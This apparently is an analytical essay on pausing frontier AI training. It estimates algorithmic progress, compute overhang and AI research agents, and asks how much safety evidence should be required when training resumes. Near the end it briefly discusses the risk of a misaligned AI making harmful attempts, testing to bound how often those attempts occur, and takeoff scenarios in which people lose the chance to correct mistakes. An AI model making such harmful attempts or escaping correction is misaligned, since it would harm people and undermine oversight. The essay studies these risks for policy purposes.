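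The experiments tested five methods in two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Each result below is the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given error, divided by the number needed with the new method. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
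| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (compute-independent) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation (compute-independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding (compute-independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three compute-independent methods together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows change in the direction the theory predicts, but neither method helped at the larger size, and the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one. Both methods also ended with a lower error than the ordinary model at the larger size, which is hard to reconcile with a score below 1. The last row matters more for a halt, because the supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model doubled in size. A small test can therefore overstate, as well as understate, how much a method will help in a large run.

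Most of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish the compute needed to discover an algorithm from the compute needed to get its full benefit. The Transformer is the clearest case. Its inventors needed less computing power than a single H100 provides, and even at that scale it matched the best earlier translation system with about a twentieth of the compute. The rest of its advantage appeared later, as training runs grew. Barnett is right that people can find such an idea on a small machine, and the MIT team is right that most of its value shows up only at scale. Josephson's claim that such advances need large compute to develop is too strong for this case. Sanderson and colleagues themselves write that researchers may first find compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

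Chinchilla, by contrast, corrected an older scaling rule that was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. The experiments behind the correction used about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer paper. Researchers confined to very small runs might have kept using the wrong rule without knowing it.

How much this matters in a halt depends on the size of the experiments that remain legal. Josephson discusses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed as true frontier runs have become rarer. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is little compared with a frontier run but still enough to reveal many compute-dependent methods. If a halt stopped only frontier runs,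 these mid-sized experiments would continue, so Josephson's reply supports Davidson's conclusion in that case.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how far researchers can get with limited hardware. Sanderson and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better. But those figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. DeepSeek also had a large cluster, although American export controls kept it from buying the best chips.

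A halt would therefore slow the discovery of some methods and leave the value of the others uncertain. Suppose the largest experiments allowed are a hundredth the size of the first permitted run. A method whose gain grows with size as quickly as the Transformer's did would then have a gain in that run about 3.6 times as large as in the experiments. For most methods the difference would be much smaller, and for some the gain would be smaller in the full run than in the experiments. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing each method at several sizes and extending the trend, but this can mislead, as it did with the scaling rule that Chinchilla later corrected.

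Large gains are also rare. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally about 10×. So progress during a one-year pause could differ greatly from even a good estimate of the average pace.

### Where the freed compute would go

OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 are a small example of how a company reassigns chips that it can't use as planned. On August 7, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure systems because of the model's possible cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed.

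OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" within research. One week at one company is weak evidence, and the staff still had other large models to work on. A halt on all frontier training would remove those alternatives. But the company would still have an expensive cluster and many untested ideas, and small experiments would be an obvious use for both. Companies could also use the chips to serve customers or to run more AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

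### AI systems as researchers

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day. People still set priorities and chose which results to pursue, and agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how often agents finish research tasks by themselves. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks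 but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 of agent time a day.

These tasks came from human researchers, so they show how well agents carry out parts of a project, not how well agents choose one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that judgement by having models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Its eight AI research tasks included selecting training data and training small language models. In each task, the model under test proposed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them on one H100. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

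Models were scored by compute efficiency. A model scored 2× if it reached in 20 hours a result that took the best expert 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3× (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Since December 2025, the best models' score has doubled every three months.

The quality of the final result, ignoring the compute used, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Models also had weaknesses that would matter in real research. The strongest humans measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while a leading model rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The human experts' solutions didn't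 contain any either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

The clean scoring probably inflated the models' results. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measure of progress, as researchers usually must. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12× to 0.54×, though four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. An agent that is good at experiments on one chip may also be less good at choosing among experiments that each use hundreds of chips.

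A halt would also change the trend itself, because the three-month doubling came from a succession of new models. Without new ones, AI researchers would largely stop improving, although developers could run more copies and let each one think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn tested longer thinking with Opus 5.0. A version that had to keep thinking between experiments was 1.38 times as efficient as the normal one (interval 0.86 to 2.18) and cost 53% more. A compute cap would do less than a halt to stop AI researchers from improving, because developers could still train better ones below the cap.

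### Whether experiments limit what AI researchers can do

More researchers help only if they can test their ideas. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor for progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. The speed of research during a pause would depend largely on how much extra labour can achieve without extra compute, and people disagree about how much that is.

The best recent evidence comes from an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026) works out what this implies for researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, and METR withheld much of the evidence from its public report.

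The calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods. If training compute keeps growing at the same pace, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2× to 3×.
2. Better methods come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Speeding up methods by 2× to 3× then takes 4× to 9× as much labour.
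3. Each new idea takes more work to find than the last, so after several months of faster progress the required increase is higher still. Cotra's rough guess is 10×, close to the 12× that Anthropic staff report informally.

If Cotra is right, AI had already multiplied the effective labour at one company several times over by the autumn of 2026. A company that stopped its large training runs could keep most of that benefit.

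METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks is too high. Once researchers work faster, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute, since otherwise their ideas wait to be tested. After allowing for this growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% and concludes that rules limiting research compute would have more effect than METR's figure suggests.

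Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Progress speeds up 3.5× if labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same, and tenfold if both rise tenfold. Halving research compute while labour stays the same cuts the pace by about a quarter. To halve the pace, a rule would have to cut research compute to about a fifth of its original level.

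The formula assumes that more labour always helps, however scarce compute becomes. If each idea instead needs a fixed amount of testing, a company whose chips are already fully used would gain nothing from a tenfold increase in labour. The result in that example could therefore be anything from no speed-up to a 3.5× speed-up, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments.

TasteVal offers some evidence that it can. A model that scores 2× has in effect doubled the available hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of experiments, since researchers don't need to run an experiment if they already know the result. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. But these experiments were small and fast, and it is harder to predict by reasoning alone how a method will behave in a large run.

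The speedup from freed chips is also limited because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, but that running more rounds takes more time. Moving ten times as many chips into research would therefore probably speed it up by much less than ten times, even if there were enough good ideas to use them all.

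### Three scenarios

Planners can estimate the pace of algorithmic progress during a pause by multiplying two factors: the fraction of normal progress that does not depend on training runs getting larger, and the speed of research relative to 2023 to 2025, the period behind most recent estimates. The result is the share of the normal rate that continues. This share applies to orders of magnitude, so if methods normally improve 10× a year, a share of one-third gives a third of an order of magnitude, or about 2.2× a year.

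| Scenario | Portion not tied to growing runs | Research speed | Share of normal rate | Gain in one year if normal is 3× | Gain in one year if normal is 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Two-thirds | 0.5× | One-third | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| Middle | Two-thirds | 1.5× | All | 3× | 10× |
| Fast | All | 2× | Double | 9× | 100× |

The research speeds are judgements informed by the evidence, not measurements.

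The slow scenario assumes that growth in training runs accounted for about a third of past progress, as the MIT results suggest, and that research also proceeds at half its former speed. Research could slow that much if the rules limited experiments as tightly as Barnett's caps, which would have ruled out about half of past innovations. It could also slow that much if AI agents added little once compute for experiments stopped growing.

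In the middle scenario, companies lose the same third but keep their staff, research clusters and AI agents. Doubling labour at fixed compute gives a speed-up of about 1.5× in Greenblatt's formula. The doubling is well below the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra infers for Anthropic because the agents would stop improving and new ideas would become harder to find. This scenario is the most reasonable starting point for a halt of about a year that leaves research legal.

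The fast scenario assumes that recent methods work about equally well at every size, so nothing is lost when runs stop growing. The near-identical slopes of old and modern Transformers give this some support. The scenario also assumes that companies move chips from large runs into experiments and that AI keeps research at twice its earlier speed, the low end of Cotra's range. Reaching the 100× figure would require both an unusually productive pause and another advance as large as reasoning models.

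The fast scenario becomes less likely the longer a pause lasts, because the same AI models would be working on harder problems and researchers would have more and more methods that nobody had tried together in a large run.

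## How capable the first permitted run would be

The capability of the first permitted run depends on how much compute the rules allow and how much methods have improved during the halt. One formula combines the two:

effective compute of first run = permitted compute × g^(sT)

Permitted compute is the number of operations the developer may use. Training efficiency normally improves by a factor of g per year, a share s of that rate continues during the halt, and the halt lasts T years. Efficiency is set to 1 on the day the halt begins, so the effective compute of the last run before the halt equals the compute that run used.

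The share s is in the exponent because it applies to orders of magnitude. Past estimates of efficiency support using values of g from 3 to 10 for planning, and s is probably close to 1 if the halt lasts about a year and leaves research legal. The table gives the gain in efficiency for four halts. If the first run uses the same compute as the last run before the halt, the gain in effective compute is the same.

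| Length of halt | Share of normal rate that continues | Gain if g is 3 | Gain if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | All | 1.13× | 1.3× |
| One year | All | 3× | 10× |
| Five years | All | 243× | 100,000× |
| Five years | One-tenth | 1.7× | 3.2× |

A six-week pause, three times as long as OpenAI's stop on reinforcement learning in August 2026, adds less than a third to effective compute. Over five years, the increase depends mostly on s. A ban that held research to a tenth of its normal pace would leave a smaller overhang after five years than ordinary research would leave after 13 months.

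### Years of normal progress

Without a halt, both training compute and efficiency would have kept growing. If compute grew 4× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute would grow 12× a year. At that rate, a 243-fold increase takes about 2.2 years (12^2.2 ≈ 243), so the first run after a five-year halt would be about 2.2 years of normal progress ahead of the last run before it.

The figure of 4× a year is close to the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for notable models, but it is a little low for the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives 5× a year since 2020 for frontier language models. An older Epoch AI study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024 for models that were among the ten largest at their release. A halt would apply to models of this kind, so 5× is the better choice.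 Effective compute then normally grows 15× a year, and a 243× increase equals 2.0 years of normal growth.

The conversion also makes the dispute about g less important. With g at 10 instead of 3, the gain over five years is about 400 times as large, but normal progress is faster too, at 50× a year, so 100,000× is worth 2.9 years. In general, if research continues at full pace and the first run uses the same compute as the last, the jump is this fraction of the halt's length:

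ln(g) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(5))

That is 41% when g is 3 and 59% when g is 10, so a six-week halt would produce a jump equal to about two and a half to three and a half weeks of normal progress.

"Normal" here means the pace of recent years. At double that pace, which METR found at Anthropic, developers would achieve a 243× gain in about one year.

### Better and more numerous chips

Hardware needs a separate factor. If the rules fix the permitted compute as a number of operations, newer chips make the first run cheaper or quicker but no larger. If the rules simply let training resume, developers can use whatever they have by then:

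permitted compute = compute of last run × h^T

Here h is the factor by which the compute a developer can put into one run grows each year. It depends on the developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so h is about 1.5 for a developer with a constant budget. At that rate, the compute available for one run grows 7.3× over five years.

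h was 5 before a halt, mainly because developers spent more each year. Epoch AI reports that training costs have risen 3.5× a year. Cheaper computing explains only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Chips would therefore add much less to the jump if budgets stood still during the halt than if developers kept expanding their clusters throughout it.

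With a constant budget, hardware improvements raise the gain after five years from 243× to about 1,800×, which is equivalent to raising it from 2.0 to 2.8 years of normal progress. They matter most when research has nearly stopped. At a tenth of the normal research rate, better methods give a gain of only 1.7× to 3.2×, and hardware improvements raise the total to between 13× and 23×.

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) warned about this hardware overhang when chips were improving more slowly. It assumed that the performance of graphics chips per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, which would make AI systems 16× faster after ten years. At Epoch AI's more recent rate, they would be about 54× faster. But that rate covers less than four years, in which performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as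 buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

In a short halt, construction that is already under way matters more than chip design. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, which is already being built, to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If a halt began at the end of 2026 and lasted until then, the largest site could have about 2.5 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 when training resumed.

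### Methods that depend on scale

Some of the most important methods improve efficiency by different amounts at different sizes of run, but the formula assumes the gain is the same at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the MIT team's results to compare two scenarios. If training compute grows as it really did, efficiency improves 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, efficiency improves only 155×, doubling about every 13 months. On this measure, s is about one-half.

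That value is hard to apply to a halt for two reasons. Forethought points out that the slower rate holds only for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a halt would freeze compute at a far higher level. Also, almost all of the 155× comes from one invention, the Transformer. Researchers would gain much less during a halt unless they found something comparable, which would benefit a frontier-sized run immediately.

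Delay can even increase the gain from a new method. Forethought gives the hypothetical case of a method that is worth 3× today but would be worth 100× if discovered later and applied with much more compute. This is a concern only if the first permitted run uses more compute than the last run before the halt, because at the same compute the method gives the same gain whenever researchers find it.

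Methods can also lose value in larger runs. Forethought cites a finding that filtering training data eventually does harm as compute grows. Researchers who tested new filters only in small experiments during a halt could therefore expect a gain that would not appear in the first large run.

The gains from new methods may also overlap, as they did in the MIT team's experiments. After a long pause, developers would have many methods that had each worked in small tests, and multiplying the individual gains would greatly overestimate their combined effect in one run.

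### Diminishing returns

The formula also assumes that research continues at the same pace throughout the halt. If the easier ideas run out and the pace halves every year, five years of research would be worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.9 years at the initial pace. The gain would fall from 243× to about 8× with g at 3, and from 100,000× to about 87× with g at 10. Nobody has measured how quickly the pace would fall, so the large figures for a five-year halt are calculations based on a constant pace, not forecasts. The assumption makes little difference for a halt of a few months.

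Extra effective compute also has diminishing returns. In the MIT team's fit for modern Transformers, the reducible error (the part that more compute can remove) shrank in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is compute. If the same exponent applied at the frontier, a 243-fold gain in effective compute would remove about 40% of the reducible error, and a 100,000-fold gain would remove about two-thirds. These percentages are rough because the experiments used very small models.

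### From effective compute to abilities

A regulator can't tell what a model can do from its effective compute or its error at predicting text. The capability score that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks is a better guide. On their scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39, and GPT-5 scores 1.05 higher than GPT-4. A six-week halt would add 0.02 to 0.04, and a one-year halt would add 0.19 to 0.39. Five years at full pace would add 0.92 if g is 3, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 1.9 if g is 10.

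These conversions are rough because the value of extra compute varied a lot between the Llama generations they are based on. It can also change when developers adopt a new kind of training. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The older trend, for models without reasoning, was 6 points a year, so a forecast based on it would have been far too low.

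An average score can also hide a large change in one ability. A model might improve modestly overall but greatly at finding security flaws, because its developers spent the pause collecting training data for that task. Evaluators can use the formula to estimate how wide a range of abilities to prepare for, but they would still have to test the finished model.

### Existing models improve during the halt

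So far we have compared the first permitted run with the last run before the halt, but by the time training resumes, people will probably be using a better version of the old model. Developers can give it new tools, improve its scaffolding and let it reason for longer. Belrose points out that cheaper hardware also helps, because a model can do better work when it has the compute to produce many ideas, compare them and check the results.

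Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, measured how much one such improvement was worth. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning and worked examples to teach a model to solve problems in steps. Ho and Berg made the estimate as follows:

1. They fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT models that relates pre-training compute to the score on a benchmark.
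2. They took the score of a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, and read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need to match it.
3. They divided that by the compute used for the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart, probably GPT-4o.

Reasoning improved o1's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions about as much as 9× more pre-training compute would have. Across several models and tests, estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Training the model to reason probably added less than 20% to the compute already used to train it.

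Ho and Berg looked at Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, which made it more expensive to use. Their estimates rest on few data points and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

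Reasoning models did much better at competition mathematics but hardly better at working out where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. This is probably because developers can check a mathematical answer automatically and reward the model for getting it right, while a story is much harder to grade. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement.

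Developers could not repeat that gain during a future halt, because today's leading models already reason. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* judged that developers could further increase the compute used for reasoning training, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. If that compute kept growing at its early rate of 10× every few months, it would match that of the largest training runs within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as training compute in general. A comparable improvement to existing models would probably need a new method.

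The rules would also determine which improvements were legal. A halt to all frontier training would forbid further reinforcement learning on the best models, because the result would surpass them, but developers could still give existing models better tools and more time to think.

If developers improve the old model during a pause, the first permitted run will be a smaller jump over the best system in use than over the last model trained before the pause. Suppose methods improve 10× in a one-year pause, and developers can apply half of that gain in orders of magnitude, or about 3.2×, to the old model. The first permitted run is then 10× ahead of the old model as it was when the pause began, but only about 3.2× ahead of the improved version in use.

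This subtraction is correct only if g includes post-training and tools, as the 10× estimate does. The 3× estimate covers only pre-training. Better tools and longer thinking would help the old and new models about equally, so the new model would still be 3× ahead of the best system in use, and more than 3× ahead of the old model as first released. Subtracting tool improvements from the 3× rate would therefore underestimate the jump.

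### Catching up or resuming at the old pace

People who debate AI pauses disagree about whether progress would return to its old trend. *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes two simplified models. In one, developers catch up with an underlying curve of progress once the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything afterwards by two years. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between the two.

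The formula gives a rough estimate of how far the halt would set back the first run. With g at 3 and training compute growing 5× a year, five years without a halt would have multiplied effective compute by about 760,000. After a five-year halt, developers using better methods and the same amount of compute would have multiplied it by only 243, which leaves them three years behind. Newer chips at the same budget would cut the delay to about 2.2 years. Even with those chips, developers would have to spend more than 400 times as much on the first run as on the last one before the halt to catch up completely.

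Stein-Perlman gives reasons to expect a longer delay than this arithmetic implies. Developers learn from each large run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. A pause would also interrupt the ways new models contribute to further progress, which include bringing in revenue, attracting investors and skilled staff, generating useful data and speeding up research.

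Even a large overhang causes a jump only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it because a rival country had pulled ahead. If officials raised the limit slowly, developers would use up the overhang in smaller steps. Stein-Perlman therefore advises anyone who designs a compute cap to plan what will follow it.

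The fear of a sudden jump was prominent in a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarises the case against a simple six-month pause. Such a pause would only slightly slow research on methods and would not slow hardware progress, so when it ended, companies would rush to train models that used six months of accumulated progress. A pause that only replaced gradual progress with a sudden jump would be counterproductive, because gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in weaker systems first.

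With the same training compute, that jump would equal about 2.4 to 3.5 months of normal progress under the formula. It would approach six months only if companies also kept enlarging their clusters at the usual rate and used all the new capacity in the first run. They might do so in 2026, since they need more chips to serve customers anyway. A rule limiting the size of the first run would prevent most of the gain from larger clusters.

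Belrose thinks a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely, meaning that one or a few AIs would become vastly more capable in a short time. In Belrose's view nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such scenarios, because people would have little time to notice and correct mistakes. Lifting the pause slowly would help only in part, since the hardware that developers could legally use would still grow faster than if there had been no pause. Belrose also doubts that governments would manage an orderly exit. Countries outside the pause would catch up, and pressure to lift it quickly would grow. (Belrose's separate claim, that alignment research would stall, comes up in "Whether safety research can catch up with the rising bar".)

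Belrose argues that takeoff would be slow without a pause, partly because each increase in compute improves a model by less. The same diminishing returns would limit the harm from an overhang, which weakens another part of this case. By the exponent from the MIT experiments, 16 times as much compute removes less than a quarter of the reducible error. Belrose could still reply that even a moderate jump is dangerous if it comes all at once, and that the total jump would be larger once better methods were included.

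### Whether a jump outweighs the delay

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (August 2023) replies that a pause delays dangerous AI directly, while the overhang is a side effect of the delay. Side effects are sometimes larger than the main effect, but the essay argues that people should doubt this in any particular case until someone has shown it.

It then considers a simple example. Without a pause, capability rises by one point in each of ten periods. With a pause, it stays at zero for nine periods and rises by ten points in the last. The pause looks worse if developers can gain ten points in one period, because safety researchers then have little time to work with the more advanced models. If working through the overhang instead takes developers as long as the gradual rise would have, researchers lose none of that time and gain the length of the pause as extra time.

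According to the essay, the rise would probably take a while because a pause would reduce demand for every input to AI progress. Companies would invest less in chip design, chip factories, research and supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. Some steps also have to happen in sequence, so more money or chips at the end would not let developers do them all at once.

A commenter on the essay estimated a far larger overhang of about 32,000× after three years. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold improvement in chips by a 64-fold improvement in methods and an 8-fold increase in spending. The chip figure came from assuming that Nvidia would release three new generations in three years, each four times as fast as the last. At the rate Epoch AI measured, a dollar buys only about 3.3 times as much computing after three years. Using that figure for chips lowers the total to about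 1,700×. Better methods account for more than half of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude.

Other commenters objected that demand for chips would hold up because people would keep using existing AI models. One argued that a pause limited to the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. The objection about demand is stronger now than in 2023, since companies earn much more from running models and the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is growing 2.5× a year. The essay's argument that every input would shrink fits a broad ban on AI research and investment better than a halt to frontier training. Even *We're not ready*, which favours pausing now, is less certain that a partial pause would be good.

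At the same training compute, the jump recovers roughly 40% to 60% of the delay, so the first run still produces a less capable model than developers would have had by that date without a halt. The halt can still be harmful if people do little useful with the time and the jump makes the new model much harder to handle. Overhang would cancel the whole delay only if developers spent much more on the first run, or if research moved faster during the halt than before it.

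### Pauses in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) looked for historical cases in which progress stopped and then caught up. Heninger examined several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and a collection of 21 case studies. A clear example would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the pause. Heninger found no example with all of these features.

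The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and the war produced jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on the record. With more at stake, someone might have built a jet car earlier, and the rise would have been smoother.

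Progress in two other technologies also slowed and then sped up, although no outside restriction had held either of them back. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then jumped back to its trend because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast periods of progress as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

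Past bans show little sign of catch-up. Industrial methods improved a great deal during Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933), so alcohol producers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger found no good price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. Nuclear power costs were falling in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules today hope to return to 1960s costs, but they don't expect an immediate drop to where the old trend would have led by now.

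Heninger offers several explanations for the lack of catch-up:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, they did so under strict guidelines.
- A ban discourages investors, who may not return in the same numbers. Skilled workers and students choose other fields, and it takes longer to win them back than to raise money.
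- Suppliers may stop improving an input if one of their main customers disappears. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower pace than to catch up. A reader discussing the survey proposed the size of navies as a counterexample. Someone replied on LessWrong that the data contained obvious errors, some by a factor of ten, and that a navy's size depends mostly on international politics.

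A reader commenting at AI Impacts raised a more serious objection. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so a pause leaves no missed progress to catch up on. AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this point, since it is the only case in which a crucial input clearly improved during the pause and the only one with rapid growth afterwards.

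The survey is weaker evidence about algorithmic overhang. Heninger looked for technologies whose inputs improved while work on the technology stopped. Under most proposed halts, AI researchers would keep working on training methods and would be barred only from using them in the largest runs. None of Heninger's cases closely resembles that. The survey also included few long pauses with an outside cause, so finding no full example among several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than it might seem.

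### A pause that breaks investment

The latest version of the argument about investment comes from wolajacy (2026), who opposes a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, published on November 30, argues that only Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and growing investment drive AI forward. On this view, investment depends on momentum and market mood and would be hard to restart once it stopped, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress, with only Moore's law left to drive improvement.

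Belrose and wolajacy both oppose a pause, but Belrose fears that AI would advance too quickly afterwards, while wolajacy fears that people would never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who wants more time for safety work could accept wolajacy's prediction and see it as a reason for a pause.

A collapse in investment would mainly lower h in the formula. Growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 1.5× if budgets stayed constant, and further if they shrank. The collapse could also lower s, because companies would have less money for researchers, experiments and AI agents. Developers who could pay for the first permitted run could still use the methods that researchers had already found.

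The prediction that investment would collapse probably applies best to a long or open-ended halt, because investors who expect training to resume on a known date have a reason to keep their data centres and staff. Income from existing models would help pay for both. But wolajacy supports the prediction with a general claim about nervous markets rather than a comparable case, so a planner shouldn't rely on a collapse to keep the first run small.

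## Whether a more capable first run needs stronger assurance

If research continues at full pace during a one-year halt, the first training run afterward could have 3 to 10 times the effective compute of the last run before the halt, even if it is the same size. How much safety evidence regulators should ask for depends partly on whether they let developers train at the old size, limit them to the old level of capability, or remove the limits altogether.

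### Three resumption bars

Let C be the training compute of the last run before the halt, and let E be the factor by which training has become more efficient since then.

- The equal-compute bar is for a run that uses C again. Its effective compute is C × E.
- The equal-capability bar is for a run with the old effective compute. Developers may use only C ÷ E operations, so the new model should be about as capable as the last one.
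- The open-ended bar is for permission to scale as far as developers like. The evidence has to cover every model they might train under that permission.

| Bar | Training compute allowed after a one-year halt | Effective compute the evidence must cover | Effect of a longer halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-compute | C | 3C to 10C | Rises |
| Equal-capability | C/3 to C/10 | C | Roughly level |
| Open-ended | No limit | About 700C to 25,000C in the first two years | Depends on how far scaling can go |

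The last row assumes that once the halt ends, training compute again grows 5× a year and efficiency 3× to 10×.

A longer halt raises the open-ended bar only under some interpretations of that bar. If regulators want evidence that will hold for two years after training resumes, the range it must cover moves up with E, as it does for the equal-compute bar. If they want evidence that covers anything developers could ever train, the upper end of the range depends on how many chips the world can build and how good methods can become, and a halt doesn't change either limit. Such evidence would be very hard to produce, but a longer halt wouldn't make it harder.

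### Why failures matter more

All of this assumes that a more capable model needs stronger assurance. The simplest reason to think so is that it can do more damage:

expected harm = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage if it does

Suppose a harmful attempt by a new model is twice as likely to succeed as one by its predecessor, and would do twice the damage. To keep the expected harm the same, developers must show that the new model is a quarter as likely to make such an attempt. If a model makes no harmful attempts in n independent tests, testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. They therefore need about 3,000 clean tests to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 12,000 to show a rate below 1 in 4,000.

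Someone could object that a more capable model also brings larger benefits, so people should tolerate more risk from it. This argument is more persuasive for repairable damage than for a catastrophe.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released but posed more risk than any earlier one (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026). The model was more capable and staff gave it more autonomy, which outweighed its better behaviour. Anthropic still called the overall risk "very low". It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not consider these errors dangerous for this model, but wrote that they reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

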